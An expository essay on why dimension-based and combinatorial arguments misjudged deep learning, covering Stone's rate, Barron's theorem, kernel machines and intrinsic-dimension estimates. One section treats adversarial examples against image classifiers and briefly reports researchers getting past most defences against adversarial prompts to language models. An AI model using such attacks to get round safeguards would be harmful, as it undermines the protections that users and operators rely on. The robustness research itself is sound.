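# Why arguments from dimension and combinatorics misjudged what deep learning could do

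## What an in-principle argument against machine learning claims

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The most successful form, deep learning, uses large neural networks. Over several decades, mathematicians, linguists and philosophers argued that no such program could become broadly competent, because images have too many pixels, there are too many possible sentences, and plans branch in too many directions. Several of these arguments rest on correct mathematics, but many of the predictions people drew from them were wrong. Similar arguments now appear in forecasts of AI risk, both those that predict danger and those that dismiss it.

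### Learning as the choice of a function

A function is a rule that gives one output for every input. Recognizing cats is a function from photographs to yes or no, and a chess player's habits amount to a function from positions to moves. A learning program receives training data, which is a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and selects one function from a set of candidates called the hypothesis space. Its users want that function to generalize, which means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. A program that only stores its training data gets every example on the list right but has no answer for any other input. Researchers therefore measure generalization on test data, which are examples they held back from training.

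In almost every real case, many candidates fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. A program's inductive bias is its tendency to select some of these candidates over others. Its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

A neural network is a function made of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result then goes to units in the next layer. Large networks have billions of parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a function, and the hypothesis space is the set of all these functions.

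Training usually means gradient descent. The program computes a single number, the loss L(θ), for how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones when its parameters are θ. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters lowers the loss fastest, and the program takes a short step that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the direction of steepest increase and η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this a great many times.

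A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It can be trained on ordinary text without any labelling, because the text already contains the next word. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and runs again.

### From a theorem to a forecast

An in-principle argument derives what a system can or cannot do from general premises, without testing such systems. Arguments of this kind against machine learning usually have three steps. The first is a theorem or a count, such as the number of possible functions. The second is a bridging premise, the premise that real tasks resemble the theorem's setting closely enough for the result to apply to them. The third is a prediction about machines, derived from the first two. The bridging premise often goes unstated, so a reader who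 has checked the mathematics may think the prediction has been proved too.

A toy example shows the argument's separate steps. A greyscale thumbnail of ten pixels by ten, with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255 for each pixel, can be any of 256¹⁰⁰ images, roughly 10²⁴¹. Each way of sorting all these images into two piles is a different function. Suppose every sorting is equally likely to be the right one, and a learner has seen the correct pile for a million images. For any other image, exactly half of the sortings that fit the data put it in one pile and half put it in the other. This proves that, under the equal-likelihood assumption, no learner can do better than a coin toss on new images.

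*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives an example of an obviously learnable task: sorting images into two piles by whether their average brightness is below 128. If the learner's hypothesis space contains only cutoffs on average brightness, a thousand random examples narrow the cutoff to the small gap between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. On average, the learner will then misplace at most about one new image in 500. This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels. The theorem is still true, but the prediction that machines cannot learn to sort images is false. That prediction relied on the bridging premise that every sorting is equally likely, which does not hold here.

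The same form of argument can also succeed when the theorem's setting and the real task are the same, as they are for the one-time pad. A one-time pad is a secret string of random symbols as long as the message it encrypts. Combining the two produces coded text that carries no information about the message. Guerzhoy grants that no learner could predict what a person using a one-time pad will write down if the pad is missing from the training data.

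Many results could serve as the first step. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists undecidability, unlearnability, limits on prediction and many others. More recently, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible in AI systems under strict mathematical definitions of the three. How much such a result implies for an actual product depends on whether the product has to meet the strict definitions, which is again a question about the bridging premise.

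### Five kinds of limit

Sceptics of machine learning have meant different things by "cannot". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses terms from the theory of computation to sort their arguments by the kind of limit each one invokes. The standard throughout is human-level language, which Guerzhoy admits is hard to define formally.

| Kind of limit | Claim |
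|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program of any sort can produce human-level language. |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but the computation would take impossibly long. |
| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but a language model cannot learn the task from a feasible amount of data. |
| Not representable | A language model lacks the capacity to do it, however its parameters are set. |
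| Category error | Producing human-level language is not a computational process in the first place. |

Guerzhoy also distinguishes between people who assert that uncomputability or intractability is a limit, which requires a proof, and people who only conjecture that it may be one.

Taken at face value, the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems is a claim of uncomputability. The theorems establish that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out what an event leaves unchanged. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy classifies his argument as "may be intractable".

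Intractability claims face a further problem for anyone who takes human beings to be physical systems. They depend on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means, roughly, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Yet a physical process on Earth produced organisms that speak. Guerzhoy argues that if producing them was intractable, then either the conjecture is false or an exponentially unlikely event occurred.

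On this reading, the "stochastic parrots" argument of Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) is one of the claims about representation. The phrase compares language models to n-gram models, an older technique that predicts each word from a table of how often it followed the previous few words. It is a theorem that, for any fixed number of preceding words, such a table cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length. The bridging premise is that modern language models work like n-gram tables. Guerzhoy translated the metaphor into this formal argument, and concedes that such translations lose nuance.

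Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are claims about learnability, including some that sound stronger. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that human-level language requires a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and that language models have none. Judea Pearl, known for work on causal inference, makes a similar claim about reasoning over interventions. Neither explains why a network could not contain the missing mechanism. Universal approximation theorems, which establish that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions as closely as one likes, suggest that it could. The remaining question is whether training on text would ever find the right parameters. The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's rule of treating any claim that models lack a given mechanism as a claim about learnability unless its author indicates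 otherwise. A critic who meant something stronger could object to this reading, but it at least makes the dispute one that can be tested against evidence.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong continuations. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, proved their forecast wrong within the year. Guerzhoy leaves open whether GPT-2 lacked only scale, or whether something like a world model can be learned from text. GPT-2's wrong answers had looked like the output of an n-gram table, with numbers put in more or less arbitrarily, which probably made the forecast seem safer than it was.

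Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, proposes five levels of learnability and argues that how far machine learning can go depends less on model size than on whether the task is learnable at all. Code ranks well because it provides dense, local feedback that a machine can check, whereas most problems in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, do not.

### Every function, or the functions people care about

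Guerzhoy judges that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from provable. Sometimes too little is known in cognitive science to define the task. In other cases, the available theorems concern the worst case (performance on the hardest possible instance), but the question is about the average case (performance over instances drawn from some distribution).

A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases. One example is satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But there is a fast method that works whenever the formula is a list of conditions with at most two variables each. We therefore learn little about how hard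 a particular formula is from the hardness of the general problem. Guerzhoy uses this comparison to argue against a 2024 proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

Theorists can prove that every learner has some function it cannot feasibly learn. A sceptic needs to show that no learner can feasibly learn one particular function, the one behind human language or human behaviour. The first claim does not imply the second, because the function a given learner cannot feasibly learn may be one that nobody will ever want to learn. Leslie Valiant's founding work on computational learning theory dates from 1984, and researchers have long known that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples. The standard illustration is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute and impractical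 to reverse.

How informative an average-case result is depends on the distribution it averages over. The coin-toss theorem about thumbnails averages over all sortings with equal weight, and its conclusion is as pessimistic as any worst-case result. The tasks people set are nothing like a random draw from all functions. Natural images have a hierarchical structure, and human chess moves obey the rules of chess, so Guerzhoy can rule out many candidate distributions before seeing any data. A learner whose inductive bias matches the structure of the remaining candidates can succeed where a blind search would fail. Convolutional networks have such a bias for photographs because they apply the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

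None of this proves that human-level language is learnable. Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown the distribution of human behaviour to be easy to learn from, that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown it to be hard, and that good inductive biases for learning it may never be found. The evidence therefore has to come from building and testing systems. A single success would refute the forecast that no learner will ever do a particular task, but a failure by today's models would not prove it.

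In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer and certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), a long-standing sceptic, calls the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* and stresses that it took months of expert human guidance. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes tests by the nonprofit METR and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's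 standard for an employee.

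## The curse of dimensionality

The curse of dimensionality is that the amount of data needed to learn an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with dimension. Dimension here means ambient dimension, the number of coordinates used to record each input, so a greyscale image has one dimension per pixel. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in 1957, in a book on dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions. He was writing about how much computation search requires, and researchers later applied the phrase to learning.

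Suppose a program looks for the lowest value of a function by checking every cell of a grid. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the grid spacing is 0.1, one variable gives 10 cells, two give 100, and d variables give 10^d. At a billion cells a second, the search takes 10 seconds for 10 variables and about 3,000 years for 20. Bellman used this count to argue against exhaustive search and for dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last stage. But dynamic programming has to compute a value for every state of the system, and the number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

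The same count applies to a learning method that relies only on nearby inputs having similar outputs. Each training example then gives little information about anything outside its own cell. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so a grid with ten intervals per coordinate has 10^784 cells. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in this format, has 70,000 images.

### Distances between random points

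Distances between random points also become more alike, relative to their size, as dimension grows. The squared distance between two random points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The typical distance therefore grows like √(d/6), while the spread around it hardly changes. In two dimensions the distance averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In 784 dimensions it averages about 11.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so most pairs of points are the same distance apart to within a few percent.

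The curse of dimensionality hurts methods that predict from neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training example, but in high dimension the closest example may be barely closer than the rest. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The closest pair were still 1.25 apart, compared with a typical distance of √2, or about 1.41.

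Gilmer and colleagues also set the simple task of telling which of two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, a point came from. A learner only has to measure the point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains why a nearest-neighbour classifier nevertheless fails on the outer sphere. Two random points on the outer sphere lie about 1.84 apart, but a random point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere lie only about 1.64 apart. The classifier therefore usually mislabels an outer point, because the nearest example is an inner one.

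These calculations assume points spread evenly in every direction. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and distances between photographs keep more contrast.

### Stone's rate

The statistician Charles Stone turned the rough count into a theorem. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered a learner that estimates an unknown function from noisy examples. The best achievable squared error, for the hardest functions of a given smoothness, is of order

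n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input coordinates, and the smoothness s is the number of derivatives the function has. "Of order" means up to a constant factor. The rate is minimax, meaning that some method achieves it on every function in the class and no method beats it on all of them.

To cut the error to a tenth, a learner needs 10^((2s+d)/(2s)) times as much data, where d is the dimension of the input and s is the smoothness of the target function. With s = 1 and d = 2, that is 100 times as much. With s = 1 and d = 784, it is 10^393 times as much, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A smoother function requires less data, but still too much when the input is an image.

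| Input coordinates (d) | Extra data for a tenfold cut in error, s = 1 | The same, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 11 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 13 times |
| 10 | 1 million times | 32 times |
| 784 | 10^393 times | 10^40 times |

### From the rate to a forecast

The argument that learning from images is hopeless runs as follows:

1. An image is a point with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.
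2. All a learner knows in advance about the right function is that it is smooth.
3. For such a learner, the data needed in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.
4. Nobody can collect that much data.
5. So no machine will learn to classify images accurately.

Stone's theorem supports the third step, and nobody disputes the first or the fourth. The weak point is the premise that the learner knows only that the target function is smooth. Some smooth functions have a small bump in every cell of the grid, each pointing up or down independently of the others. These functions make the worst case so bad because a learner can't use an example from one cell to predict the bump in the next. Other smooth functions depend on a single pixel. A learner that knows which pixel matters needs only 32 times the data to cut its error tenfold, even if the image has a million other pixels.

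The theorem covers every possible method, so a better algorithm can't escape it while the class of functions stays the same. Any escape has to come from some further fact about the tasks or the data. The physicist Matthieu Wyart notes in the slides *On the learnability of hierarchical data* that the pessimistic argument implies "no algorithms should work", and concludes that since they do, the data must be highly structured. One proposal is that natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Another, which Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) defend in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, is that useful functions are built from small parts.

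Neither Bellman's count nor Stone's theorem is itself a forecast about learning machines.

### Barron's reply

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron proved a rate for neural networks in which the exponent does not depend on dimension. The theorem covers functions that can be written as a sum of waves (a Fourier transform) without too much weight on the high frequencies. Barron measured this weight by

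C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

where ω is a wave's frequency and |f̂(ω)| is its strength in the function f. If C is finite, some network with one hidden layer of m units approximates f, over a ball of radius r, with average squared error of at most (2rC)²/m. Ten times as many units cut this bound tenfold, whether the input has two coordinates or 784.

The advantage comes from adjusting the hidden units to fit the function. Barron showed that if a method fixes its m building blocks in advance and adjusts only their weights in the sum, its worst-case error on the same class cannot fall faster than order m^(−2/d). At d = 784, cutting this error tenfold would take about 10^392 times as many building blocks.

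The condition on C is strong. C can itself grow exponentially with dimension, and the error bound then does too. C is guaranteed to be finite if f has continuous derivatives up to roughly order d/2, but for functions that smooth, Stone's rate is already about n^(−1/2). So Barron's result is consistent with Stone's, and its rate is better because it applies to a narrower class of functions. Like the universal approximation theorems, it shows only that good parameters exist.

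### The curse as a case for deep networks

In the early 2000s much research in machine learning was on kernel machines, which compare a new input x with stored training examples x₁ to xₙ and add up the results:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The program learns the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²), which is close to zero when the inputs are much more than σ apart.

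Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, argued that local kernel methods inherit the curse. For classical kernel regression with n examples in d dimensions and a kernel of width σ, the expected error is C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A wider kernel averages over more examples, which shrinks the first term, but it also blurs the function, which increases the second. The width that minimizes the total gives an error of order n^(−4/(4+d)), which is Stone's rate for s = 2.

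They show that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least k training examples if the correct answer has to switch between yes and no at least 2k times along some straight line. Parity, the question of whether a string of d bits contains an even number of ones, is an extreme case of such variation. A machine whose Gaussians all have the same width and are centred on such strings needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to compute parity, which is over 500 million for 30 bits. If the centres can be anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough.

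Bengio and colleagues rejected the conclusion that functions that vary a great deal, such as parity, are unlearnable without strong prior knowledge. A very short computer program can calculate parity, so a learner with an inductive bias towards short programs would need few examples to learn it. They expected methods that rely only on smoothness to be insufficient for the problems of artificial intelligence, and hoped for more research on other kinds of learner.

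In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) used the curse of dimensionality to argue for deep networks. They pointed out that a capital U and an O in the same place share more pixels than two copies of the same U a few pixels apart, so a method that compares whole images will tend to confuse the letters. They also considered finding two small patterns that can each appear anywhere in an image. With 10,000 possible positions for each, a kernel machine needs a separate template for each of the 100 million combinations. A network with local detectors can look for each pattern separately, so adding the second pattern only doubles the work.

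Bengio and LeCun also gave a biological example in which the bridging premise fails. If every wiring of the millions of fibres in the optic nerve were equally likely, the genome could not encode the right one and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. But a good wiring keeps neighbouring fibres next to each other, which is easy to specify. They expected the tasks that matter for intelligence to be a similarly tiny and describable subset of all functions.

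So these researchers did use the curse to make a forecast, but only about one family of methods, and it has held up fairly well. Deep networks took over image recognition from about 2012. Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart (2020), in *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants*, later found that kernel regression still suffers from the curse even when the target depends on only a few of the input coordinates. In their setting, the error falls as a power of the training set size with an exponent of about 1/d, where d counts all the coordinates, including the irrelevant ones.

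### Is all learning extrapolation?

A related argument holds that networks only interpolate between their training examples, and so will fail on anything outside them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested the geometric version of this idea. They counted a new input as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, and as extrapolation otherwise.

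For points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, an older theorem gives a threshold of about 2^(d/2)/d examples. With many fewer, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull. The threshold is about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions and about 10^115 in 784. It doesn't help if the data vary only along a curve, because a curve can twist through all the dimensions of the space. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

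Real images behaved similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed three image collections through a trained network and sampled random sets of its 512 internal features. With 10 features, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14% for MNIST, 1% for the large photograph collection ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images also lie outside the hull in a 64-dimensional feature space, though it calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

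The classifiers still do well on these test images, so falling outside the hull does not mean a model will fail. This refutes the argument that networks cannot work because they only interpolate, at least if interpolating means staying inside the hull. The classifiers' success is weak evidence that networks can handle new kinds of situation, since the test images came from the same source as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that ordinary generalization requires extrapolation when data have high intrinsic dimension, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the field needs a better definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

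Extrapolating to a different distribution is harder, but high dimension does not always make it worse. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain functions of infinitely many variables, where some variables matter much less than others. The error still falls as a power of the number of terms in the approximation, though possibly a smaller power than on data from the original distribution. The loss is greater in one dimension, where a method has to give up exponentially fast convergence to extrapolate stably.

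### Adversarial examples

High-dimensional geometry has been a better guide to one real weakness of deep networks. In 2013 researchers found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image, often invisible to people, could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The best-known geometric proofs explained this weakness in 2018, years after it was found, but they also gave reasons to expect it to last.

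Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from their two spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found none.

They then proved a bound for the inner sphere. If a classifier is right on a fraction p of it, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

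Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. To keep its errors as far as possible from most points, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, so a cap with even 1% of the area must reach close to it. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate puts the nearest error about 0.1 away on average.

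Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for any classifier on a sphere of radius 1. Take a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. A random point of that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d−1)ε²/2)

V is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. If the class is spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2, and with d = 784 and ε = 0.1 the probability is at least 97%.

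Like Stone's rate, the bound matters in practice only if real data meet the theorem's conditions. It is useless when V is very large, and natural images are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions, but the best possible robustness, relative to the size of the images, stays the same. They also compared enlarged MNIST with CIFAR-10, which has about as many dimensions but more varied images, and found classifiers for CIFAR-10 far easier to fool. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the dimension, and that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed.

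Gilmer and colleagues also found a gap on real data. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the data and lay 6.59 away from the average image. An ordinary trained network had a slightly lower error rate, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore allows much more robust classifiers at the same accuracy. Adversarial examples are avoidable even on the spheres. A simpler network learned to separate the spheres perfectly from 50 million examples, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that is nearly perfect with a modest amount of data.

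Many of these proofs assume that the classifier makes some errors on normal data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends a different kind of bound, which applies even to a classifier that makes none. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks of any fixed depth with random weights. Training changes the weights, so the proof does not establish the same result for trained networks.

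The weakness has persisted in practice. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels, compared with nearly 100% for the best classifiers on unaltered images. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data, and estimated a similar limit for people, because some attacks change what the image shows. Language models have a comparable problem with adversarial prompts, which the theorems about spheres do not cover. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against such prompts and got past most of them in more than 90% of attempts.

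## The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

The curse of dimensionality depends on the number of coordinates used to record an input, but real inputs may vary in far fewer ways. One standard test collection contains 698 pictures of one sculpted face. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 coordinates, yet three numbers determine the whole picture: the camera's horizontal position, its vertical position, and the direction of the light.

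As those three numbers change smoothly, the picture moves along a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space of possible pictures. This surface is a manifold, a shape on which a fixed number of coordinates is enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. That number, d, is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because latitude and longitude locate any place on it.

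The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near manifolds of much lower dimension than the space they are recorded in. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two arguments for it from a 2016 textbook. First, randomly chosen pixels almost never form a meaningful picture, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. Second, slightly changing a photograph's brightness or contrast gives another plausible photograph, so each photograph has close neighbours. These arguments make the hypothesis plausible for images, but they don't give a value for the intrinsic dimension d.

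### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Most estimates of d start from the fact that the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d. Doubling r takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 2^d times as many on a d-dimensional manifold. An estimator called TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point:

1. For every data point, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
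2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. If the points nearby are evenly spread, the probability that μ exceeds a number t is t^(−d). This is because the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, and a ball with 1/t of the radius has t^(−d) of the volume.
4. It follows that log μ averages 1/d, so one divided by the observed average is an estimate of d.

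If μ is the ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest, log μ averages 0.5 on a flat surface and 1/30 in 30 dimensions. So in 30 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 3% further away than the first.

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, applies the same idea to k neighbours. In the version that Pope and colleagues used, the estimate from n data points is

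d̂ = [ (1/(n(k−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( T_k(xᵢ) / Tⱼ(xᵢ) ) ]^(−1)

where Tⱼ(xᵢ) is the distance from point xᵢ to its j-th nearest neighbour, i runs over all the points and j runs from 1 to k−1.

On the face pictures, TwoNN gives 3.49 and the maximum-likelihood estimator gives 4.34, fairly close to the true value of 3. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compared eight estimators on samples of 1,000 points from spheres of known dimension. Five of them, including TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator, underestimated the dimension by more as it rose towards 20. Random noise raises the estimates, because it scatters points in every direction at the small distances that the estimators measure.

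### Measurements on images

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to seven standard image collections, with k between 3 and 20. The table gives their results for five of them.

| Collection | Coordinates per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 11 to 23 |
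| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

To check the method, they needed images whose dimension was known. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and set all but a few of the numbers to zero. Such a network cannot add dimensions, so the number of independent ways its pictures can vary is at most the number of values left free. With ten left free, the estimated dimension for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10.

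The check worked less well at higher dimensions. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates for 64 free numbers ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, and the estimates for 128 were no higher. When an estimate is about 30, the true dimension could therefore be much larger. Estimates for CIFAR-10 from other methods ranged from 7 to 96. Pope and colleagues preferred the maximum-likelihood figures because the alternatives did badly on the basenji pictures.

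Later work has widened the range of estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Near a real image, the model's corrections point back towards the manifold, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of directions that lead off it. Subtracting this from the total number of dimensions gives the manifold's dimension. For MNIST, the method gave between 66 for the digit 1 and 120 for the digit 2, roughly ten times the earlier figures. *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of scenes filmed at six light levels, has clean daylight frames with a lower intrinsic dimension than the standard collections. The paper attributes this to the similarity of successive video frames.

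All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, which is good evidence that images have low-dimensional structure. But the evidence for any particular value of d is poor, and the value matters a great deal because d appears in an exponent.

### Does lower dimension reduce the need for data?

Pope and colleagues also used BigGAN to test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, and trained a network to tell the breeds apart. The more numbers they left free, the more training pictures the network needed to reach a given error on 1,700 test pictures. They then kept 128 free numbers and resized the pictures to widths between 16 and 256 pixels. This changed the ambient dimension by a factor of 256 but had little or no effect on how much data the network needed.

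Pope and colleagues got similar results on real images. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 in a growing number of directions, the estimated dimension rose, and the amount of data needed generally rose too. In tests on pairs of classes from four datasets, pairs from datasets with a higher estimated dimension mostly took more examples to learn, with some exceptions when examples were few. They concluded that intrinsic dimension matters for learning, but that other properties of the data matter too.

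The result for image size counts against any forecast that uses the number of pixels in the exponent. The result for free numbers is harder to interpret, since pictures with more free numbers also look more varied. It shows that more data is needed as intrinsic dimension rises, but it doesn't establish the exponential rate that the theory gives for the worst case.

### Learning rates with intrinsic dimension

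Mathematicians have proved versions of Stone's rate in which intrinsic dimension replaces ambient dimension. In 2019 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed that deep networks can approximate smooth functions on a manifold with a number of parameters whose growth depends on the manifold's dimension, and derived learning rates from this. In 2020 Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved that the squared error can fall at Stone's rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where s is still the smoothness of the target function but d is now the intrinsic dimension. They defined d by the number of boxes needed to cover the data, which is about ε^(−d) for boxes of side ε. This definition works even if the data do not form a smooth manifold. Like Barron's theorem, these results concern the best network of a suitable size and do not prove that gradient descent will find it.

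Replacing ambient by intrinsic dimension makes an enormous difference. For a function with s = 1 on ImageNet pictures, cutting the error tenfold would take about 10^75,265 times as much data if d were the number of pixels. But the requirement can remain hopeless after the replacement:

| Intrinsic dimension (d) | Extra data for a tenfold cut in error, s = 1 | The same, s = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (highest estimate by Pope and colleagues for MNIST) | 32 million times | 27 times |
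| 30 | 10^16 times | 100 times |
| 43 (their highest estimate for ImageNet) | 3 × 10^22 times | 270 times |
| 100 (typical of the diffusion estimates for MNIST) | 10^51 times | 22,000 times |

The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million images. Even at d = 26, the lowest estimate, a grid with ten intervals per coordinate has 10^26 cells, far too many for a learner that relies only on nearby images having similar labels.

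A better method can't remove this requirement either. In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues proved that when any family of functions with complexity n is used to approximate all functions with k derivatives of bounded size on a d-dimensional manifold, the worst error is at least of order n^(−k/d), apart from a logarithmic correction. The bound does not depend on the ambient dimension. With d = 30, a tenfold smaller error requires a family about 10^30 times as complex if k = 1, but only about 100 times as complex if k = 15.

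So low intrinsic dimension can explain the success of deep learning only if the target function also has some other helpful property. It might be very smooth along the manifold, or it might have compositional sparsity, meaning that it can be built from parts that each depend on only a few inputs. The manifold hypothesis shows that the pessimistic argument was badly wrong to assume that an image's dimension is its number of pixels, but correcting that premise alone is not enough to predict that deep learning would succeed.

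### The 4/d prediction

When researchers train a series of larger and larger networks on plentiful data, the loss L often falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

L ∝ N^(−α)

Such a relationship is called a scaling law. For language models, researchers at OpenAI measured α at about 0.076 in 2020, so halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the intrinsic dimension of the data determines α.

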